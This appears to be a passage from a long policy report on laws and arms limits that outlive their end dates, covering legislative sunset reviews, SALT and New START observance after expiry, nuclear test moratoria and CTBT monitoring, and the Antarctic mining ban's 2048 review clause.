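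The moratorium lapsed for five weeks in 2001 and for thirteen months from November 2003. Congress restored it both times, the second time retroactively, so a state that had introduced a tax during that gap would have gained little. More extensions followed, including several of less than a year. In February 2016 Congress made the ban permanent as part of a trade bill, and the exemption for the older taxes ended in 2020.

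This conversion had little to do with any new study of the question. Internet companies and their customers wanted the ban to stay, and after 18 years a new tax on internet access would have been unpopular. State and local governments stood to lose revenue, but most of them had never collected it.

### Why legislatures renew

The usual explanation for renewal is that the beneficiaries are organised. A licensed profession gains a great deal from a board that keeps out competitors, while each customer loses too little to attend a hearing. In the Common Cause survey, pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators gave for voting against the evaluators' advice, and a third of respondents said they heard only from licensed professionals. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favours smaller government, complains that interest groups also use sunset bills to add to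 an agency's powers, because the legislature has to pass the bills in some form.

Baugus and Bose expected to find that legislators threatened boards to attract donations and favours. They looked for committees that were more partisan than the whole legislature and included its leaders, and found both features together in only one of 25 states. They admit that the test is indirect, but they came to prefer another explanation, that the end date gives the legislature bargaining power over the executive.

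For example, suppose an agency's policy can lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The legislature wants 3, the governor wants 8, and the agency follows the governor. Each side loses one point for every unit between the policy and what it wants, and the governor would lose 6 if the agency disappeared. Without an end date, the governor vetoes any bill to move the policy to 3, and it stays at 8. With an end date, a veto means that the agency lapses, so the governor prefers to sign the bill and lose 5 rather than 6.

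But the legislature has to be willing to let the agency expire. If it would also lose 6 from a lapse, the governor can refuse to sign anything except an unchanged renewal, and the legislature does better to accept that and lose 5. If it would lose only 4 from a lapse, its threat to let the agency expire is credible. The Texas dental board lapsed in 1994 after failing to reach a compromise that legislators wanted, and they recreated it the next year. In the Section 702 dispute, the court approval means a lapse would do almost no harm to either side until March 2027, so neither has had much reason to give way.

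Legislators may also renew a law because they lack the time to reconsider it. If so, they would renew it for a short period, at the deadline, as part of another bill and without changing its text. The stopgaps for the PATRIOT Act, the internet tax ban and Section 702 fit this description, as does Alabama's three-hour session. But time pressure does not explain why the states changed so many of the agencies they kept. Baugus and Bose collected a small, unscientific sample of 15 reviews, of which seven ended in renewal with significant changes and five in renewal without them.

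Those changes are the best evidence that some reassessment takes place. In a Common Cause survey, about six in ten states said their legislatures accepted at least three-quarters of the evaluators' recommendations, and a third said agencies had improved their conduct before a review. Common Cause had campaigned for these laws, so its survey may overstate their success, but the Texas commission similarly reports that 80 percent of its recommendations have become law since 2001. The reassessment is mostly about how an agency should work and rarely about whether it should exist.

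A clear federal example is the PATRIOT Act's business records power, which came up for renewal in June 2015. Congress renewed it but banned its use to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden had revealed the bulk collection programme two years earlier, and a federal oversight board had then found no case in which it made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. This new information and the approaching deadline both contributed to the ban.

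Among the halts, organised interests predict whether a measure lapses or is renewed better than evidence does. Gun owners and manufacturers wanted the weapons ban to lapse, internet companies wanted the tax ban to stay, and Swiss farmers valued their market for unmodified food. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the weapons ban for the Justice Department in 2004, expected a renewed ban to have small effects on gun violence at best. That was a respectable reason to let the ban expire, but few legislators changed sides because of it. Interests explain the other federal lapses less well. In 2020 and 2026, most members who voted supported some form of renewal, and the powers expired because Congress could not agree on the terms.

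These federal and Swiss cases cannot show how often laws with sunset clauses expire, because they are famous, mostly as a result of a fight. Daniels makes a similar complaint about research on ending public programmes, which usually rests on single case studies, each with its own peculiarities. The state counts are a better sample, though they consist largely of minor boards and often come from the bodies that run the reviews. In less famous cases, a programme can also continue after its legal authorisation lapses. Congress authorises many federal programmes for a fixed period and continues to fund them after it ends. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion in 2024 appropriations for programmes whose authorisations had expired.

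## Strategic arms limits observed after expiry or without ratification, 1977–2026

Governments can also observe limits on nuclear arsenals that are not legally in force. Since 1977, three American agreements with Moscow on strategic weapons (the long-range missiles and bombers that can reach the other country's territory) have expired, and a fourth never took effect. Both governments still mostly observed the limits after 1977, in the early 1980s and after 2009. Since February 2026, only Russia has publicly promised to do so.

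### The SALT I freeze after October 1977

The Interim Agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in May 1972 and ran for five years. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on modern submarines, and the United States up to 710. A protocol, reprinted by the National Academies, required each new submarine launcher beyond a set number to replace an older launcher.

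The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other by satellite, without on-site inspectors, and each promised not to hide its launchers. This was enough to count silos and submarines. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind on dismantling 41 old launchers, acknowledged the delay and caught up within months.

The parties had planned to have a successor ready. The *Vladivostok Agreement* of November 1974 provides for a new agreement to run from October 1977 to the end of 1985 and cites good prospects of finishing it in 1975, but the talks took until 1979. In the summer of 1977, American officials discussed whether to extend the old agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance did not want Congress debating SALT at that point, and another official noted that a Soviet refusal would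 be awkward. They postponed the decision.

American law barred the government from accepting an obligation to limit its forces without a treaty or an act of Congress. In late September Vance therefore declared only that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with the Interim Agreement after it expired on 3 October, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. Moscow issued an almost identical statement within days. Neither statement had an end date, and either government could have withdrawn its own at any time.

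Both sides observed the freeze. The Soviet navy removed the missile sections from older submarines as new ones entered service, and the United States built no new silos. Both expected a successor agreement, so they had little to lose by waiting.

### SALT II without ratification

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, and no more than 1,200 could be such launchers. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never held one.

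A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification, but that duty ends once the state makes clear it will not join. Ronald Reagan had called SALT II fatally flawed and did not seek ratification. But in May 1982 he promised not to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and the Soviet government took a similar position.

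This informal arrangement preserved the treaty's ceilings but not its reductions. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers in 1979 and would have had to scrap about 250 under the treaty. With no treaty in force, it kept them, and American officials came to treat 2,504 as the informal Soviet limit.

By 1985 the United States had to give up existing missile launchers to stay within the treaty's limits. A new submarine, the *Alaska*, carried 24 multiple-warhead missiles and would have taken the American total to 1,214. Reagan kept the total to 1,198 by having the 16 missile tubes of an older submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, disabled. The treaty would have expired that December even if the Senate had approved it, but the United States stayed within the limits for most of another year.

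In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its force decisions on the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. On 28 November the Air Force put its 131st cruise-missile bomber into service. This brought the combined total of these bombers and the 1,190 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles to 1,321, one over the limit. The Soviet government responded that it would stay within the limits for the time being.

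### The gap between START I and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991 and in force from December 1994, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It had a fifteen-year term and extensive inspections, with American monitors stationed permanently outside a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk.

START I expired on 5 December 2009, before its successor was finished. The day before, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to keep working together "in the spirit of" the treaty, but inspections and data exchanges stopped and the monitors left Votkinsk. The two presidents signed New START in April 2010, the Senate approved it that December, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, fourteen months after START I expired.

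Both countries stayed below the old limits, but this took little restraint. Both were already reducing their forces, and a separate 2002 treaty still obliged them to cut deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. That treaty had no inspections of its own and had relied on those under START I, so the lapse removed the means of checking a limit that was still legally binding.

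### New START from suspension to expiry

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Its term was ten years, with an option to extend it by up to five. The two governments extended it by the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. After that, only a new agreement could legally extend the limits.

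Verification had broken down well before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would stay within the limits. Russia then stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States stopped sending its own in response. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department still assessed that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, although it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

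On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after expiry if the United States "acts in a similar spirit", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The offer included no verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one instead.

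Axios reported that day that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed informally observing the limits for six months while talks resumed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes this as a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no such agreement. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). He also said there was reason to believe that the United States was in no hurry to do so.

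Russia's promise therefore resembles the Soviet statement of 1977, but the United States has not made one of its own. This left the United States free to expand its forces without breaking a promise. It also left Russia unsure what the United States would do, which reduces the value of any restraint the United States does exercise.

The Federation of American Scientists calls the period since New START expired in 2026 the first since 1972 with no treaty capping strategic nuclear weapons. That is true only if SALT II, which was never ratified, counts as a treaty in force, because no legally binding cap on offensive strategic forces existed between October 1977 and December 1994. Unlike in 1977 and 2009, the governments now have no successor agreement close to completion.

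### Forces and talks in late 2026

The last figures under the treaty's counting rules are the 1,549 deployed warheads Russia declared in September 2022 and the 1,419 the United States published for March 2023. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February 2026. That does not mean it had broken the limit, because the estimate includes bombs at air bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

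In May, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still described a Russian build-up beyond the limits as a choice Russia could make, and assessed that Russia could load hundreds more warheads. Without inspections or new declarations, outsiders cannot confirm that either country has stayed within the old limits since.

The reported six-month understanding would have run out in early August, with no negotiations under way. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington had refused to discuss Russia's proposal. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) quotes the Kremlin's complaint in late September that talks should have started "yesterday". In November Russia and its allies formally expressed regret that the proposal to preserve the limits had failed, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That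 Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no timetable and, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out, contained no steps toward limiting arsenals. The next day Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said the meeting might be a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal two- or three-party arms control talks (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026)).

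China is the main obstacle to the broader treaty that Trump wants. It has more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, which is a small opening at best.

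### Why governments keep to expired limits

Two countries that can already destroy each other gain little immediate advantage from breaking a limit on strategic weapons and adding a few hundred warheads. If breaking the limit is worth only 3.2 instead of 5 in the repeated game introduced earlier, the necessary continuation weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. Even if the other side takes three rounds to notice, a weight of 0.45 is enough.

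Keeping to expired limits is also easier when a government has already planned its forces around them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States and Russia both designed their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. Because new submarines and silos take years to build and are visible to satellites, a government can wait for evidence of a build-up before starting its own. It also has a political reason to wait, similar to the one after the American nuclear test moratorium expired in December 1959, when neither side wanted to be blamed for resuming tests first.

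Loading more warheads onto existing missiles is much faster and harder to see. The Federation's estimates show how uneven the warning time would be.

| Forces | Warheads they could add | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for weapons stored at bomber bases |
| American submarines | 400–500 realistically | Many months |
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Slower than submarines |
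| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Relatively quick |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 | Not estimated |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | Not estimated |

If the United States and Russia loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely, partly because filling every submarine missile would leave commanders no way to fire a smaller number of warheads. New START's warhead limit is harder to maintain informally than the launcher limits of the 1970s, because satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries.

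### Inspections go first

Satellites can observe without any country's consent, but inspectors need a treaty in force to give them permission to enter bases and legal immunity while they are there. Governments also need the treaty as legal cover for handing over secret data. When START I lapsed, the two presidents could promise to respect its spirit, but their statement gave the monitors at Votkinsk no legal basis to stay.

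In June 2026, Ryabkov said that the hotlines between Russia and the United States still worked and that arrangements covering missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place (Kunitsyna, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). These help prevent a test launch from being mistaken for an attack, but they do not reveal how many warheads either country has deployed.

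Judging by the State Department's finding for 2024, satellites and other national intelligence can on their own rule out a large Russian build-up, but cannot settle whether Russia is a few warheads over the limit. This may be good enough for military purposes, since a few warheads would make no difference. It is much worse politically, because opponents of restraint can cite a possible violation that nobody can disprove.

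The Federation describes a proposal by one of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton to make satellite monitoring more cooperative. States would agree to let satellites count missile launchers and track bombers. That could restore confidence in launcher numbers without on-site visits, though verifying the warheads inside missiles would remain a problem.

### Stability or a reward for cheating

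Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, argued for accepting Putin's offer because of China. In testimony described in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, she warned against having to respond to China's build-up and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at the same time. In her view, Russia could add warheads sooner than the United States because it never stopped deploying missiles with multiple warheads. The Federation's figures suggest that the American reserve is at least as large, so her argument depends on how quickly each country could add warheads. A year of mutual restraint would have given the United States time to prepare with almost no disadvantage.

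Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment expects Russia to keep its strategic forces fairly stable anyway and to compete in cheaper, less regulated areas, according to Russia Matters. If she is right, informal observance is likely to last but achieves less, since Russia would have behaved much the same without it.

Opponents say that observing limits with a government that has broken its obligations rewards the violation. Russia refused inspections and withheld data, then offered to keep the part of the treaty that limited American forces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that New START required reductions only from the United States, because Russian deployed forces were already below the limits when it took effect. That is more an objection to the original terms than to observing them for another year. Christopher Yeaw, an American arms control official, objects that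 the treaty covered only two of six categories of weapons: American and Russian strategic forces, but not Chinese ones or any country's shorter-range weapons (RFE/RL). His objection is a stronger argument for seeking a broader treaty than for giving up the limits before one exists.

The disputes of the 1980s provide better evidence about cheating. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union declared one, then deployed a second, the SS-25, and called it a modified version of the older SS-13. The treaty permitted modifications if the missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it could carry, changed by no more than 5 percent. Reagan called the SS-25 a violation. In 1991, the Soviet Union declared throw-weights for START I of 0.6 tonnes for the SS-13 and 1.0 tonnes for the SS-25, a difference of two-thirds, which strongly supports the American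 charge.

The two sides also argued about telemetry, the signals that a missile transmits during a test. SALT II banned encrypting these signals when doing so impeded verification, but did not specify which signals mattered. The United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. Soviet negotiators asked which data the Americans needed, and the Americans declined to say because an answer would have revealed what their intelligence could intercept. The Soviet Union also made accusations, including that shelters over American missile silos obstructed satellites.

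Critics had warned of this problem before SALT II was complete. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warns that incremental violations could alter the military balance. Much of the Soviet cheating did occur where the rules were vague or hard to check. But the Soviet Union did not build hundreds of extra launchers while the United States held back, and the SS-25 carried only one warhead.

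Ratification would not have prevented cheating either. The clearest Soviet violation of the decade was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty while that treaty was fully in force. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989. A stronger objection to informal observance is that the injured side has few responses short of leaving. Reagan could not insist on inspections under a treaty that his own government refused to ratify, so he answered violations of one set of rules by deploying a bomber that exceeded a different limit, which did nothing to remove the SS-25s. START I did more to address the telemetry dispute, because it required both sides to broadcast nearly all test data unencrypted and to hand over the recordings.

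## Nuclear test moratoria since 1985

After the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union tested underground for more than twenty years. The Soviet Union stopped testing unilaterally in 1985, then resumed after almost nineteen months because the United States had not joined. A second round of moratoria, each set to last a year or less, began in 1991. As of late 2026, the governments still say they observe them, long after the original end dates.

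### Gorbachev stops alone

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to all Soviet nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States also stopped testing. The Reagan administration refused. It argued that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, that nobody could adequately verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests.

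Gorbachev extended the halt anyway, first to the end of March 1986 and then until the next American test. The United States tested in April, and the Soviet government said it was free to resume. But after the Chernobyl accident later that month, Gorbachev extended the halt to August, and then to the end of the year. In December the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

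The United States had carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet moratorium. In the repeated game, a party that holds back alone gets the worst payoff, so the Soviet Union should have resumed testing much sooner. It probably lost little by waiting, because it already had a large arsenal and the halt won it goodwill abroad and allies in the US Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, though it gave up the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev that October. In 1987 the Soviet Union returned to roughly its old pace, with 23 tests compared with 27 in 1984.

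The halt also changed the argument about verification. In July 1986, the Soviet government let American seismologists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, set up instruments to record tremors near its main test site in Kazakhstan. A quarter of a century earlier, Khrushchev had called more than three inspections a year espionage.

### The American law of 1992

The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990. Protests in Kazakhstan led to the closure of the test site there in August 1991, and that October Gorbachev announced a new one-year halt. Russia took over the halt when the Soviet Union broke up, and extended it. In April 1992, France suspended its tests for the rest of the year.

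The last American test, code-named Divider, took place in September 1992. Congress imposed the moratorium that followed, though Losey (2025), in *Experts*, credits President George H. W. Bush. Bush objected to the provision but signed it a month before an election, as part of a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. The law divided the following years into three periods.

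| Period | What the law allowed |
|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | No tests |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | At most 15 tests, and no more than five in each yearly reporting period |
| After September 1996 | No tests, unless a foreign state tested after that date |

The tests in the middle period were mainly for checking weapons with modern safety features. One test a year could instead check a weapon's reliability if the president certified that this was vital. One a year could also be British, since Britain used the Nevada site. The limit of five tests a year was only slightly below the six American tests of 1992, but the restrictions on their purpose left little room for developing new weapons.

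Before any of these tests, the president also had to send Congress a report with a schedule and a plan for reaching an international test ban by 30 September 1996. Congress then had 90 days to disapprove. This procedure was more important than the length of the first halt, because the halt would continue after the nine months unless the president had asked in advance to resume testing.

### From nine months to thirty years

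The weapons laboratories and the Pentagon wanted President Bill Clinton to use some of the 15 tests, but Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary argued against them. On 3 July 1993 Clinton extended the halt to September 1994, provided that no other country tested. He judged the existing weapons safe and reliable, and thought more tests would hurt the chances of a treaty.

China tested three months later. Clinton told the Energy Department to prepare for a test, but he did not order one. He extended the halt by a year in March 1994, and in January 1995 he extended it until a test ban treaty took effect, assuming that governments would sign one by September 1996. The United States never conducted any of the 15 tests.

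The last part of the law lost its force in May 1998, when India tested a nuclear weapon. Under the law, a test by any other country lifted the ban on American testing, even if that country's weapons mattered little to American security. Pakistan tested later that month. Two successive presidents could have used the law's condition as an excuse to resume testing, but no American tests followed. Since 1998 the American halt has rested on presidential policy and on the country's signature of the test ban treaty.

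Pressure also came from a second commitment, the promise to negotiate a test ban. According to Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, that promise was central to winning unanimous consent to the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Countries without nuclear weapons had given up the end date on their own treaty commitments partly in exchange for it.

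### France and China finish first

France resumed testing in September 1995, almost four months after that extension. President Jacques Chirac, elected in May, had announced in June that France would conduct eight tests in the South Pacific by May 1996. He wanted to certify a new warhead and gather data for computer simulations that would replace testing, and he promised to sign a complete ban afterwards. The first test set off riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French goods. France stopped after six tests, in January 1996, and then dismantled the site, which would make it much harder to resume testing again.

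China had never joined the halt. It carried out seven tests between October 1993 and 29 July 1996, and began its own moratorium the next day.

Both countries were getting their tests in before a ban, as all three nuclear powers had done in the autumn of 1958. This is an ugly way to begin a halt, but it probably made the French halt easier to keep, because a government that has collected the data it thinks it needs has less reason to resume testing later. The number, dates and purpose of the tests were also public, so other governments could tell a final series from a return to regular testing.

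### A treaty that has not taken effect

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions everywhere and has no end date. A party may leave on the same grounds as under the 1963 treaty, but with six months' notice instead of three.

The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Nine of them have not. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. As of September 2026, the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The rule was meant to cover every country able to build a bomb, but it gave each of the 44 a veto,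 much as the WTO's consensus rule gave each member a veto over the customs moratorium. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty in 1999, and approval needed a two-thirds majority in favor.

| Country | Total tests | Last test | Status of the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | September 1992 | Signed |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | October 1990 | Ratified 2000, revoked 2023 |
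| France | 210 | January 1996 | Ratified 1998 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Ratified 1998 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed |

So the ban is also observed informally, though it has a stronger legal basis than the expired missile limits. Rusten argues that China, Russia and the United States, as signatories, have a legal duty not to act against the treaty's purpose. That duty ends if a signatory makes clear that it will not join, and the United States has come closer to doing so than before. In October 2025 it voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, the only country to vote against it, and explained that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification".

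The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but the five powers in the table understand the term to include any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows with each generation of splitting atoms. Under this "zero-yield" standard, any of the experiments that Los Alamos secretly conducted in 1960 and 1961 would be a violation if it produced even a slight supercritical reaction. Subcritical experiments, which stay below that threshold, are legal.

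### Replacing explosions with simulation

The weapons laboratories could tolerate an end to testing because, in return, the United States funded a large stockpile stewardship programme from the mid-1990s. Scientists take apart and examine ageing warheads, X-ray mock implosions, fire lasers at tiny fuel capsules to reproduce conditions inside a bomb, and set off high explosive around plutonium in subcritical experiments underground in Nevada. They feed the results into computer models, which they check against data from the old tests. France and Russia run their own programmes.

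Clinton also attached conditions to American support for the treaty, as the Joint Chiefs had in 1963. If the government could no longer certify a weapon type critical to deterrence without testing it, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty. This is in effect a condition for ending the moratorium, with a specified decision-maker and a yearly review. Rusten reports that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that there is no scientific, technical or military need to resume testing.

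The officials who certify the weapons also run the programme, so they have some interest in finding that it works. But the laboratories had an equally strong interest in testing before 1992, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still defends testing as a responsible way to ensure the weapons work. The officials' repeated reports that tests are unnecessary are therefore fairly good evidence that the programme works. Relying on models instead of tests best suits the countries with the most testing experience, because their models draw on hundreds of explosions. Rusten argues that China, which has conducted 45 tests, would gain more from a general resumption than the United States or Russia.

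### What the network can detect

The treaty's monitoring network is already operating, although the treaty has not entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects data from seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound detectors and samplers that look for radioactive particles and gases. The plan is for 337 stations and laboratories, and Rudaw quotes the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, as saying the network is more than 90 percent complete. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests, the last of them in 2017.

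CTBTO (2026) puts the detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, 2 to 3 percent of the yield of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had hoped for an underground threshold of five kilotons, ten times as high. At known test sites the instruments can detect much smaller explosions, because analysts can compare a new tremor with recordings of old explosions at the same place. A 2020 study cited by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, suggests that this comparison could reveal underground explosions of a few tons.

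A country could try to hide a test by decoupling it, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the blast. Teller had described this method during the first moratorium. The best result on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, but the National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in harder rock. A 300-ton test there would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons, which is far below the general detection threshold but possibly detectable at a well-studied site. The tester would also have to dig the cavity and could not be sure how well it would work.

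Tests this small have some military value. According to the National Academies, explosions under 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs.

If a tremor might have been a nuclear test, the treaty allows an on-site inspection, provided 30 of the 51 members of an executive council vote for it. The sensors have kept operating during the delay, but no inspection can take place until the treaty is in force. Sensor monitoring also continued without inspections after the strategic arms treaties expired.

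### "On an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump posted that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis", and that the process would begin immediately. Days earlier Russia had announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Pentagon tests missiles while the Energy Department is responsible for explosive tests, so the order might have meant either kind of test. On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions".

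In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave a different explanation, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, accused Russia of supercritical tests and China of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He also said China had conducted a decoupled explosion on 22 June 2020. Another official later gave the explosion's magnitude as 2.75.

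A rough calculation shows why the charge is hard to settle. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tons for an ordinary underground explosion, or about 100 to 200 tons if decoupling reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from much larger tests. They are compatible with the American account, but a small earthquake could also explain the signal.

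The CTBTO's stations recorded two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart, and Floyd said that the data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal with some features of an explosion but could neither confirm nor refute the charge, because earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station records them. To rebut the charge, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited Floyd's first statement, that the network had detected nothing consistent with a test explosion. That statement does not rule out a test, because the network is not expected to identify explosions this small.

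If "equal" in the American phrase means matching tiny supercritical experiments, the United States could resume testing without anyone outside Nevada being able to tell. Officials have not announced any such tests. In a 2017 plan, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American weapons, estimated that it would need six to ten months for a simple explosive test and two to three years for a fully instrumented one. A simple test ordered in October 2025 could therefore have taken place by August 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations noted in September 2026 that none had.

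On 30 September 2026, the United States conducted a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) described it as an experiment to improve the detection of decoupled tests. Russia had questioned similar experiments in 2023 and 2024. China, Russia and the United States have all been expanding their old test sites, and in satellite images, digging for a detection experiment looks much like digging for a nuclear test.

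Rusten proposes placing standard neutron detectors at the sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The head of the NNSA publicly put forward the idea in 2023. The countries concerned could consent to this without waiting for the treaty, but they have not.

Russia has consistently tied its position on testing to what other countries do. According to TASS's *Preparations for nuclear tests, US actions*, President Vladimir Putin asked his ministries on 5 November 2025 for proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests, and warned that Russia would respond if others tested. In February 2026 its ambassador in Geneva predicted a "domino effect" if the United States abandoned its moratorium (AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026)). The Kremlin denies that Russia or China has tested in secret.

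None of the five powers has openly exploded a nuclear device since July 1996. No one has independently confirmed the accusations against Russia and China, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) stressed in October. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, told the newspaper Kommersant that Russia intended to keep strictly to its moratorium, but that ruling out a return to testing altogether would be too optimistic.

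## The Antarctic mining ban and its possible review from 2048

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, although many people believe it will expire in 2048. Governments agreed to the ban in 1991 in the Madrid Protocol, an environmental addition to the Antarctic Treaty, and it took effect on 14 January 1998. Fifty years after that, in 2048, any of the states that run Antarctic affairs can call a conference to review the protocol, but the ban continues by default whether or not one does.

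The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* traces the common but mistaken belief in a "50-year ban" to this review clause. In 2016 the treaty's members passed a resolution to correct the mistake, according to the program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. They warned against it again at Helsinki in 2023. Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet that has investigated Antarctic politics, objects that officials who correct the myth tend to leave out that the ban can still be lifted.

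### The mining convention of 1988

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and science, but did not deal with minerals. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway). Some of the claims overlap, and most other governments recognise none of them. Article IV of the treaty suspended the dispute by providing that nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Mining would reopen the dispute, because someone has to license an oil field and collect the royalties.

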